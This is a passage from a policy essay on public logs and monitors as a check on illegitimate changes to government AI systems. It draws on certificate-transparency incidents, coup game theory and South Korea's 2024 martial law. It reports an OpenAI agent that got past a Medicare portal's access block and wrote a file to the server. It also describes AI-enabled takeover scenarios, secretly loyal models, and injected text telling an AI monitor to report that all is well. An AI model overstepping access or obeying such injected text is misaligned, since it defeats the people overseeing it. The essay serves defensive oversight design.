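| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | No such requirement | None; regulators can demand logs | Database entries, except for policing, migration and biometrics | Yes for high-risk uses, but not for defence or national security |
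| Australian tracker | Yes, for the statements | One university, which keeps copies but countersigns nothing | Agencies' statements | No, only what agencies say |

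## Who reads the log, and how long detection takes

Witnesses never read entries, and a system that rejects unlogged changes will still load the sentence about one party's donors once the tax agency has logged it. Monitors have the job of noticing what such a sentence does. They read the log's entries, usually with the help of software, and raise an alarm about suspicious ones. Anyone can be a monitor, including an audit office, a newspaper or an opposition party.

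### What a monitor does

If the parliamentary auditor set up a monitor for the tax agency, her software would repeat these steps every few minutes:

1. Fetch the newest checkpoint and check the agency's signature, the countersignatures and their dates.
2. Obtain a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted.
3. Download the new entries and recompute the root, which shows whether the agency sent all of them.
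4. Test each entry against fixed rules. Two people on the current list of approvers must have signed it, it must cite a legal power, and it must include test results from before the change took effect.
5. Compare the fingerprint in the live system's attestation with the newest entry for that system.
6. Raise an alarm if any check fails, and queue the remaining entries for a person to read.

Certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Treitz (2026) in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, warns that a monitor cannot guarantee it has fetched every entry, so a fraudulent certificate may sit in a log unnoticed. The tax agency's log would have only a few thousand entries after ten years, so a laptop could download and check all of them.

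The rules in step 4 catch careless or rushed changes, but software cannot judge whether the cited law allows a change. No general rule would have caught the donors sentence if two officials had signed it and attached the tests.

Certificate monitors have a similar limit because, as Treitz notes, whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the website's owner knows. The approvers named in an administrative change likewise know whether they approved it, so the monitor should send each entry to them for confirmation, through a channel that the agency's administrators do not control. This would expose a stolen credential within hours, but not two approvers who colluded, so the people affected by a change need to read the log too. A political party could search every public entry for its own name, much as companies search certificate logs for their own domains.

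Treitz points out that a monitor also cannot find a certificate that a log's operator promised to add and then left out, unless somebody shows it the signed timestamp. Google therefore collects a sample of timestamps from Chrome users who have opted in, and checks that the logs contain the matching certificates. In a formal analysis, Treitz found that Certificate Transparency can reliably identify the guilty parties only if the log's operator is honest. Google's auditing removes the need for that assumption, but gossip between readers does not. A government could do the same with the printed codes proposed earlier for audit letters. Tax advisers' software would forward the codes to a monitor, but only with the client's consent, because each code reveals that somebody is under audit.

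### The time condition

An alarm helps only while somebody can still undo the change. Four delays come first: the change has to reach the log, a monitor has to notice it, somebody has to verify that it is what it appears to be, and an institution has to act. The scheme works in time only if

logging + reading + verifying + acting < time until the change is irreversible

Detection time starts when the change takes effect. The change becomes irreversible when the people who could reverse it lose the power to do so, for instance because a usurper has dismissed or arrested them.

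The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the arrangements for reading.

| Delay | Weekly review by an audit office | Monitor with a person on call |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| Reading | 7 days | 20 minutes |
| Verifying | 30 days | 2 hours |
| Acting | 60 days | 6 hours |
| Total | 98 days | 8 hours 30 minutes |

In a slow takeover, a president might need 180 days of biased tax audits to ruin the opposition's donors before an election. The weekly review would stop the audits with 82 days to spare. In a fast takeover, a security chief might switch off a filter on the police's AI systems at 10 p.m. and need until 10 a.m. to arrest his opponents. The weekly review would be too late, but the monitor with a person on call would succeed with three and a half hours to spare, provided that this person answered the phone and a judge or minister was willing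 to act before dawn.

If the security chief needed only two hours, both arrangements would fail. They would work if changes to filters, keys and administrators took effect only 24 hours after they entered the log. He would then need 26 hours from the time his change was logged, and the person on call would have 17 and a half hours to spare. This depends on the system enforcing the wait. The wait also delays legitimate changes by a day, which is tolerable for a new administrator's account but not for an urgent repair.

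An auditor may become suspicious of a slow takeover too late. Suppose the president loosens the tax agency's prompt once a month, starting on day 0, and each edit looks harmless. If the auditor becomes suspicious only at the fifth edit, on day 120, she has 60 days left but needs 98. If her software compares each new prompt with the one in force a year earlier, she might become suspicious at the third edit, on day 60, and have 120 days left.

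### Three certificate incidents

Some of these delays have been measured in the web's certificate system. One case from before public logs existed is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also served the government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry and reported in *Black Tulip* (2012) that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion.

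DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The interception became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user wrote on a Google support forum that his browser had blocked the site. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, so it could reject one that other programs would accept. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder's first success. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

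DigiNotar's own logs were little help to the investigators. The company generally kept them on the servers the intruder had taken over, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering, so they could not treat the absence of a suspicious entry as a sign that nothing had happened.

By 2015 some certificates had to appear in public logs. On 14 September that year, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and announced this four days later (Somogyi and Eijdenberg 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec had created the certificate during an internal test, and it was valid for only one day, so it had expired before the announcement. An attacker could have used a malicious certificate with the same lifetime before the public heard of it.

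Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more within a few minutes, using only the public logs. A second audit by Symantec added 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice back to 2009. It lasted so long partly because Chrome required logging only for certificates with extended identity checks, and only from January 2015. In response, Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. Symantec's incomplete first count suggests that an operator's audit of itself is a poor substitute for outside readers.

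A later case is more worrying for a government log because the entries were public and still nobody acted. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website names for millions of devices. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its systems. It revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one issued in May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months.

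The first public report came on 1 September 2025, on the forum Hacker News, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare received two direct reports over the next two days and misjudged both. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare noticed a mailing-list report that morning and declared an incident 69 minutes later. By evening Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, was blocking the certificates. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

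Almost all of the delay came before anyone read the entries, since collecting them is quick. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how long the monitoring service Censys took to discover new certificates in 11 busy logs, and the median was well within the merge delay, which Treitz puts at up to 24 hours. A certificate can be in a monitor's database within a day and go unnoticed for a year and a half. These incidents also provide no figures for a government that resists, because Symantec and Fina both cooperated once outsiders had complained.

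### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused the agent some of the information it requested, and the agent got around the block. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

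This incident is useful here because emails and text messages tabled in parliament make it possible to time each stage of the response. It was not an administrative change, since the agent did not alter an AI system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the break-in | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
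| OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sat unread | 10 September, 2.42 a.m., to 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35 and a half hours |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Word reached the prime minister's office | Nine days after the email | 92 days after the break-in |

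OpenAI had the records of its agent's actions all along, but it found the break-in only during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Conger and colleagues report that in every case of agents misbehaving at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the company learned of it only afterwards. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent the weeks between August and September validating and investigating the facts. Verification is necessary because a false accusation would damage whoever made it, but taking a month to verify would be too long in all but the slowest takeover.

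The unread email is a more ordinary failure. OpenAI sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff found it in a daily sweep. That delay of 35 and a half hours is longer than the 26 hours available in the example of the two-hour takeover with a day's notice. A monitor should send its alarms to named people in at least two institutions, by telephone as well as email, and go to the next person on the list if nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes.

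### Silence as an alarm

An administrator who deletes an entry risks leaving proof of the deletion, but one who unplugs the log's server can blame a breakdown. The agency should therefore issue checkpoints on schedule even when nothing has changed, and monitors should treat a missing checkpoint as an alarm.

DigiNotar shows how easily people overlook a check that has stopped reporting. Its staff discovered the false certificates only when they repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared issued certificates with the company's records, and it reported a mismatch as soon as it ran again, on 19 July. In April 2025 a whistleblower at the US National Labor Relations Board alleged that somebody had disabled logging while staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had access to the agency's systems. The agency denied giving them access and said it had found no breach.

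Checkpoints have to be frequent enough to catch the kind of takeover the government fears. With hourly checkpoints, a server that missed one in a thousand would miss about nine a year. If the monitor waited for three misses in a row before alerting anyone, it would avoid nearly all of these false alarms but lose three hours, and in the overnight example there are only three and a half hours to spare. For police and military systems, a checkpoint every ten minutes would cut the wait to half an hour. Planned maintenance also needs a rule, because a plotter would choose to act then. The agency could announce the maintenance in the log beforehand, and the system would accept no changes until checkpoints resumed.

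Monitors can also stop reporting because of neglect, lack of money or a court order. Each one could publish a signed note every hour with the number of the last entry it had read and whether it had raised an alarm. If the notes stopped, other monitors would know to ask why. If an entry later turned out to have only one approver, a signed note that covered it and reported no alarm would be evidence against the monitor. Treitz claims to offer the first formal model that can hold monitors accountable, as well as certificate authorities and logs.

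### Too many alarms

Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns its customers about suspicious certificates, yet it missed the ones for its own address. It said its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and its filters were not good enough for its staff to keep up with the certificates they had to review by hand. It also said it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they were so noisy. If a company with this much expertise and a strong interest in the result left some of its alerts off, a ministry or a small newspaper probably will too.

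A government with 400 AI systems and five changes a week to each would log 2,000 entries a week. A rule that wrongly flagged one entry in 20 would produce 100 false alarms a week, or more than 5,000 a year. A real attack might come once in a decade, if at all, and by then the staff reviewing the log would have seen tens of thousands of false alarms. If the rule wrongly flagged one entry in 1,000 instead, there would be two false alarms a week, and a person could investigate both properly.

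The monitor should therefore alert someone immediately only for violations that are clear and dangerous, such as a missing second approver, an unannounced change of keys or a missing checkpoint. Other oddities can wait for a daily list. A plotter might set off harmless alarms for weeks so that readers stop looking, so a rising rate of alarms is also worth investigating.

Drills would show whether anyone is still paying attention to the log. An outside tester, with the knowledge of one or two senior judges, could log a harmless change that breaks a rule and time how long a person takes to respond. Governments could then replace the invented numbers in the time condition with measured ones. The agency's staff should not know the dates of the drills, and the log should later record which entries were tests.

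### AI as a monitor

Forethought expects AI's speed to make governments harder for people to oversee. But it argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they leave records of their reasoning that other AI systems can review. An AI monitor could read all 2,000 weekly entries and explain each one in plain language. It could also rerun the auditor's tests on invented tax returns whenever a new entry appeared. This would cut the delay before an entry is read from days to minutes and might shorten verification by hours.

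An AI monitor is itself an AI system with administrators, and anyone who can edit its prompt can tell it to ignore the entries that matter. Forethought warns that even a perfectly aligned AI is dangerous if it loyally serves a person who is staging a coup, and a monitor that belonged to the same ministry as the system it watched could end up serving such a person. If both systems used the same developer's model, the monitor might also share the secret loyalty it was supposed to detect. The log entries could also contain text aimed at the monitor, such as a comment in a prompt telling any AI reader to report that all is well.

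Several AI monitors would be safer than one if different developers built them and different institutions ran them. If each missed one bad entry in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss the same entry only once in 125 times. Their mistakes would probably be related, since developers train models on much the same text, so all three would miss the same entry more often than that. More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flagged one entry in 50, together they would flag nearly 120 of the 2,000 entries a week. The on-call person should therefore be alerted only to entries that at least two monitors flagged, and the rest should go on the daily list.

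Each institution should also record changes to its monitors in a log that another institution reads. Ordinary software should keep testing the simple rules, because a program that counts signatures has no loyalties and cannot be persuaded to miscount. People should still read every change to administrators and keys, as proposed earlier, and every change to the monitors, because a person who has read an entry can testify about it in court.

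### Who pays the monitors

Website owners have a reason to watch certificate logs, but many find it too difficult. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) attributes the rise of commercial monitoring services partly to the cost and complexity of monitoring the logs oneself. These services read the logs for many customers and email each one about certificates for its domains. This costs everyone little, but customers have to trust the service to report what it finds.

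Nobody owns a government's prompt the way a bank owns its domain, so a monitor has no obvious customer. Every citizen would benefit from one, but each could leave the others to pay for it. Software and storage would cost little, but keeping someone on call around the clock takes about five people. At $150,000 each, staffing one monitor would cost about $750,000 a year, and a country would want several.

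The operator should not choose and pay the log's only monitor. When DigiNotar suspected trouble in July 2011, it hired a security firm, which reported two days later that the intruder had compromised one of the servers that managed certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later found that the intruder had compromised all eight. They had far more time, so the difference is weak evidence about the first firm's honesty, but a client that wants to hear that a problem is over may stop paying for further investigation.

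A legislature could fund its audit office to watch the log, ideally with a budget fixed for several years so that a usurper's allies couldn't cut its funding. Opposition parties could pay for another monitor from the public funds that many countries give to parties, and foundations and newspapers could support others. Forethought wants civil society to build an automated tracker of executive orders, emergency declarations, procurement decisions and reclassified documents, and to file systematic requests for government AI records. A monitor that combined such a tracker with the log could notice, for instance, that an agency had replaced its administrators on the night a leader declared an emergency. Forethought's main doubt is how much difference this work would make, particularly for classified systems, where the only monitors would be cleared overseers whose budgets depended on the state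 they were watching.

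## Whether exposure can deter or stop a seizure of power

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and the person on call confirms that a security chief has switched off a filter on the police's AI systems. The log has then served its purpose, and someone has to act on the alarm at some personal risk. Most people will first want to know whether anyone else will act too.

### Coups and common knowledge

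Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person acts on a guess about what the others will do, rather than as a battle or a kind of election (Good Authority, *anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

Suppose ten commanders receive an illegal order and eight of them want to refuse. Refusing is worth 5 to a commander if enough others also refuse, because the constitution survives, and −10 if too few do, because he goes to prison. Obeying is worth 0. If he puts the chance that enough others will refuse at *p*, refusing has an expected value of 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than two-thirds. All eight may therefore obey an order they oppose.

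Telling each of them privately that the order is illegal might change nothing, because each already knows that but doesn't know what the other seven think. Michael Chwe, whose work on this problem Singh draws on, argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people in this position need common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A radio broadcast comes close to creating it, because each listener can assume that the others are listening too. This helps explain why plotters seize radio stations.

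A public log could help a plotter's opponents in the same way. A minister can deny a rumour, and someone who believes it cannot tell who else does. Anyone can check a logged entry, and because witnesses countersign only one version of the log, a reader who finds an entry knows that every other reader can find it too. But Fina's unauthorised certificates were in public logs for 18 months without becoming common knowledge, so an alarm about a dangerous change has to appear somewhere that officials and journalists already look.

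A classified log is less effective at letting readers know that others have seen the same entry. Five cleared overseers might each read an alarming entry without knowing whether the other four had seen it. The system already has to collect their acknowledgements before it loads a change, so it could also show each overseer who else had acknowledged the entry and when.

AI could also help plotters spread false claims of success more effectively than a radio broadcast. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and every copy tells its user at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If officers' devices displayed advice only when the adviser's configuration was in the log, the altered adviser would stop working across the whole army, and officers would have reason to suspect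 tampering.

### Whether takeovers need secrecy

Forethought argues that takeovers typically need secrecy because so many people would object that exposure would defeat them. It makes this claim in one sentence of a list of project ideas and cites no cases. Military coups fit the claim until the troops move, after which the plotters want as much publicity as possible.

The case for exposure is weaker for executive coups. Davidson told AXRP that Hungary's government has gradually removed checks on its power, and that opponents of Venezuela's head of state had once put him in jail. Citizens of both countries had warning. But Davidson also pointed out that such leaders have so far needed a plausible justification that supporters can rally behind, so they have to hide whatever it doesn't cover. A president can publicly defend tougher tax audits, but he can hardly defend an instruction telling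 the auditing model to treat the other party's donors as high risk. A log is most likely to embarrass a leader by revealing details like this.

### South Korea in December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law was partly public and partly secret, and the secret part took much longer to come out.

| Date | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024, late evening | Yoon declares martial law on television, and troops surround the National Assembly | At once |
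| 3 December, 10:53 p.m. | Yoon calls Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, on a secure phone and tells him to "round them all up", by Hong's account | 6 December |
| 4 December, early morning | Lawmakers get past the blockade and vote unanimously to end martial law, which has lasted about six hours | At once |
| 6 December | Somebody remotely erases data from the secure phones of Yoon, Hong and the Seoul police chief | 26 May 2025 |

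The Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that the defence minister had told military counterintelligence to arrest 14 leading politicians, including the speaker of the assembly. If those arrests had happened quickly, there might have been no vote. Lawmakers knew they had to hurry without a leak or a log, because Yoon had announced martial law to the whole country. His broadcast helped his opponents coordinate at least as much as it helped his supporters. Forethought notes that commanders who refused orders probably prevented something worse.

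Exposure of the secret part came too late to stop the attempt, but it helped establish who was responsible. Three days after the call, Hong told a parliamentary committee about it and showed lawmakers the record on his phone. The head of the intelligence service, Cho Tae-yong, claimed that Yoon had given no order to arrest politicians. On 18 November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Cho's prison sentence of two and a half years for that false statement, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief* (2026).

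Reports that somebody later erased officials' phone data are largely confirmed. The presidential security service ran the secure phones and could log one out remotely, which wiped its call logs and messages. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Intelligence service suspected of deleting data on former president's phone* (2025), Cho and the head of the security service, Park Jong-joon, spoke by telephone shortly before the deletions. Police found traces of the deletions in the service's server records, as Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case* reports. Yoon maintained at a hearing in October 2025 that nobody had deleted the records, according to Asia Business Daily's account.

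Judges have disagreed mainly about the motive. A press photograph of Hong's screen had exposed the president's secure phone ID. In May 2026 a district court acquitted Park, accepting that he had approved deleting the accounts as a security measure (*Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial*, Financial News, 2026). It also found that he had arranged to collect the police chief's phone but had not ordered anyone to delete its records. On 14 October the Seoul High Court reversed the acquittal and sentenced him to a year in prison, saying that it could not rule out an intent to destroy evidence (*High court overturns acquittal of ex-PSS chief over phone data deletion*, The Korea Times, 2026). The courts also found Cho guilty of deleting phone call records.

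The investigators were fairly lucky to get the server's records, which were automatically deleted every two days. Police spent more than three weeks recovering most of them (Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Encrypted Phone Server Records Related to 'Yoon Arrest Prevention'*). The security service controlled both the phones and the server, so a more thorough official could have destroyed the records on both. The staff's reluctance also helped. On 7 December Yoon allegedly suggested to Park's deputy that the service deal with the phones of three military commanders, but the staff did not carry out the deletion. An AI agent with the right credentials might have deleted the data in seconds.

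Associated Press' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the court upheld findings that Yoon had falsified the martial law proclamation and later destroyed it. A witnessed log would have dated the document and exposed its removal.

### When an attempt pays

A would-be usurper who weighs the odds gains *V* if the attempt succeeds and loses *C* if it fails. If *d* is the chance that exposure defeats the attempt, its expected value is

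(1 − *d*)*V* − *dC*

A plotter expects to gain from an attempt as long as *d*, the probability that it fails, is less than *V*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is how much he values power and *C* is how much he fears failure. If *V* equals *C*, he will try unless *d* exceeds 0.5. If *V* is nine times *C*, *d* must exceed 0.9 to deter him.

The earlier example, in which each of four links in the chain held four times in five, gives a *d* of about 0.41. By itself, that would deter only plotters for whom power is worth less than about 70 per cent of what they stand to lose. But attempts also fail for other reasons. If half would fail anyway, and the log independently stopped 41 per cent of the rest, the total chance of failure would be about 0.70, enough to deter anyone whose *V* is less than 2.4 times *C*. If AI then replaced so many reluctant officials that only one attempt in five failed for other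 reasons, the total with the log would be about 0.53. On these invented figures, the log would roughly restore the 0.50 chance of failure that a plotter faced before automation.

In *When Coups Win*, Capozza assumes that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the danger, so the share of coups that succeed reflects the odds plotters are willing to accept. That share is close to one-half, which in the terms used here means that *V* is about equal to *C*. Capozza also notes that the share has barely changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply. If his model is right, the benefit of a good log would be coups that are never attempted, which are very hard to count.

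AI may make *V* higher than it was in those cases. Davidson and colleagues argue that a successful usurper could replace even his closest allies with AI systems and hold power indefinitely. Few laws could raise *C* enough to match such a high *V*.

Accomplices are easier to deter than leaders. A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison, his defence minister to 30 years, the national police chief to 12 and the Seoul police chief to 10, according to Koo, in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. A police chief who helps a coup might hope for a promotion and risk a decade in prison. If his gain is a fifth of his possible loss, a *d* above one-sixth would deter him, and even a mediocre log could raise *d* that high. This is a strong argument for requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes. The rule forces a leader to recruit somebody who has much less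 to gain, and the log records that person's signature.

The penalties for destroying records are too light. Park received one year for deleting data that might have helped to prove a crime punishable by life imprisonment. Anyone guilty of the larger crime would willingly risk the smaller sentence. Heavier penalties for tampering with a log would help a little, but keeping copies where the plotter cannot reach them is more useful.

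Catching people early may also mean punishing them less, because an administrator whose unlawful prompt is discovered after a day can call it a mistake and perhaps lose only his job. Early exposure therefore raises the chance of detection, *d*, but lowers the penalty, *C*, and a patient plotter could try again through someone else. The law could make it an offence to hide or mislabel an administrative change, whatever the motive, so that prosecutors would not have to prove an attempted coup from a single prompt.

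Deterrence depends on what the plotter believes, so even a log that works perfectly will not deter someone who thinks nobody reads it. Davidson and colleagues think many people might be opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if a clear chance arose. A visible obstacle could deter them even if a determined person could remove it.

### What audits of ordinary corruption suggest

Nobody has run an experiment on whether logs deter coups, but economists have tested whether the prospect of inspection deters theft. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages were told beforehand that government auditors would certainly examine their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4 per cent. Engineers later took samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The unexplained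 gap between official and estimated spending was about eight percentage points smaller in the villages that expected an audit. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery, so researchers could compare places that differed only by chance. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found about 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited. They attributed this mostly to fear of legal consequences, since an audit raised the chance of later legal action against corrupt officials by about a fifth.

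Both results suggest that officials respond to the risk of exposure when somebody with the power to punish them is watching. The weak effect of the Indonesian meetings is a reason not to rely on public readers alone. But the findings may not carry over to seizures of power. Unlike a village head who steals cement, a successful usurper can abolish the bodies that would investigate or try him. A modest risk can outweigh the modest sum a village head gains from each theft, but a usurper stands to gain far more. Officials may also switch methods. In Indonesia, relatives of the people in charge got more jobs on audited projects. Similarly, a plotter who knew that prompt changes were logged might plant instructions in case files instead.

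The audits are better evidence about a corrupt administrator who wants to use the agency's AI system to favour a friend's company, because that person's position is much like the village head's. If a log deters many such small abuses, it also keeps quiet, unquestioned changes from becoming a habit that a future usurper could exploit.

### Lawful-looking changes and open takeovers

A legal adviser can usually find a statute that seems to permit a change, and a reader who sees it cited may hesitate to call the change a coup. Yoon argued that declaring martial law was within his powers. The district court disagreed in February 2026, holding that a declaration meant to disable the legislature could be insurrection "even if it appears to be an exercise of constitutional authority" (Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026). The judges treated Yoon's claim that the opposition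 had abused its majority as a motive, not a lawful purpose.

A court that can look past the form of an act to its purpose need not accept that the statute cited in a log entry authorised the change. However, the court in Yoon's case ruled 443 days after he declared martial law, and his appeal was still open in November 2026, with a verdict due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)). That is too long to wait to learn whether an order to the army's AI systems was lawful. Courts need the power to suspend a change within hours if it might be unlawful, and to rule on it fully later.

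A log is less useful against a president who redirects government AI openly, because it adds little to what everyone already knows. But even open takeovers have hidden parts, as when Yoon announced the decree but not the plan to arrest politicians. A log could also show that the system running today differs from the one a president described, and he would find a dated series of changes hard to explain away. This would help his opponents argue their case, but it would not give them the votes or court support they need to win. The early steps of an executive coup often require most citizens to accept them, and a log is unlikely to stop a takeover that most citizens have accepted.

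### Speed and backlash

Forethought says in a footnote that being better informed would not protect a society against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but it expects information to matter a lot when leaders erode checks slowly. The time condition from the discussion of monitors explains the difference. If the change becomes irreversible before anybody can act, *d* is close to zero, and the prospect of later exposure through the log cannot deter the attempt.

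The best answer is to slow the takeover, both through the waiting period for changes to filters, keys and administrators and by dividing control. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. A usurper would then have to change several systems with different administrators. If he needed three and the log gave a 41 per cent chance of defeating him on each, the chance of defeating him at least once would be about 79 per cent, assuming the three were independent. Neither measure helps against systems that were already loyal to him when delivered, because he doesn't need to change them.

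Exposure might also provoke the seizure of power it is meant to prevent. A plotter who hears that a monitor has noticed his first change may act that night. In South Korea, the deletions came on the same day as Hong's testimony, which suggests how fast officials can react once a secret is out. An early attempt should at least be weaker, since the plotter will have altered fewer systems and won over fewer people. An alarm about a critical system should first stop all further changes to it and only then reach the public, so that the plotter gains nothing by rushing. The delay has to be short, perhaps an hour, and the monitors should publish the alarm automatically when it ends, or the people who receive the early warning could suppress it.

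Supporters may rally to an accused leader, especially if the accusation comes from his rivals. Yoon's lawyers called the verdict against him predetermined. A monitor run by an opposition party will meet the same response, even if its evidence is sound. An alarm carries more weight if a second monitor, run by people with different political sympathies, confirms it. The proof should be simple enough for a hostile newspaper to check.

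A false alarm could do more harm than a missed one. Officers who dislike a president might use a suspicious log entry as an excuse to remove him and claim to be saving the constitution. An alarm should therefore trigger only a pause and a hearing, and should never authorise anyone to use force or take over a system.

### When nobody is left to refuse

The remaining objection is the most serious because it follows from the reason for keeping a log. If AI has replaced the officials and soldiers who might refuse, people who learn of a takeover may have no way to resist it. Davidson and colleagues warn that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working once a government can replace the strikers. A junta like Ghana's, which gave up power because it needed the cooperation of people who disliked its rule, could have stayed in power with AI systems that obeyed it.

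A log cannot stop someone who already commands the police, the army, the payment systems and the power grid through AI and needs nothing that another institution could withhold. It can help before that point, while each newly automated government system still needs data or money from others who can withhold it. An agency should therefore not automate a task that people could have refused to do, such as detaining protesters, until its system and those of neighbouring agencies reject unlogged changes. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader might find some protections hard to remove alone, because other powerful people also benefit from them. This is more likely if the protections are already in place when the leader wants to remove them.

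### Who could still act

The institutions that could respond to an alarm would all need certain powers in advance, because a usurper will not grant those powers during a seizure.

| Who | What they could do | What they would need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Suspend a change while they consider whether it is lawful | A judge on call at all hours, clear rules on who may apply, and a way to send a signed order directly to the AI system |
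| Legislature | End an emergency, or withdraw the authority for a system | Its own copy of the log, the right to vote from any location, and a law giving its vote immediate effect |
| Vendors | Withhold updates or the key to the weights | A contract that permits this, protection from retaliation, and permission to report a change to a court |
| Remaining staff | Refuse to approve a change, stop a system, or testify | Legal protection, a direct line to overseers, and a stop control that their superiors cannot disable alone |
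| Other agencies' systems | Refuse data, money or commands | A rule already built into the software that no single minister can change |

South Korea's legislature could act quickly because the constitution obliged the president to lift martial law if a majority of lawmakers demanded it. Lawmakers did not have to persuade a court or wait for an investigation, but they did have to get into a building that soldiers and police had surrounded. A legislature that could hold an emergency vote remotely would be harder to block, though it would need a secure way to identify its members, and a usurper might cut the network.

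Vendors may be the only people outside government who understand the model, but they often cannot see how officials use it. A vendor that could switch off an army's AI at will would also be a danger to the state. Its contract could let it withhold new updates or keys once a court had suspended a change, without letting it alter a running system on its own.

Remaining staff need protection during an attempted seizure of power, not only at a tribunal a year later. One way to provide it is to require two approvals for sensitive changes. An official can then block a change by not signing, without defying anyone publicly. A leader can replace the official, but the log would record the change of administrator, and the replacement would have to wait 24 hours before approving anything.

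A suspension should return the system to the last configuration that nobody had disputed. Switching it off instead could stop benefit payments or disable an air defence, and a hostile state might then try to trigger alarms. The courts, the legislature or the overseers could each order a return for up to 72 hours, and a second body would have to agree to anything longer. This limit would stop an opposition party from blocking every policy it disliked. Nobody could use the power to install a new instruction, so an institution that abused it could delay a government but not take control of its systems.
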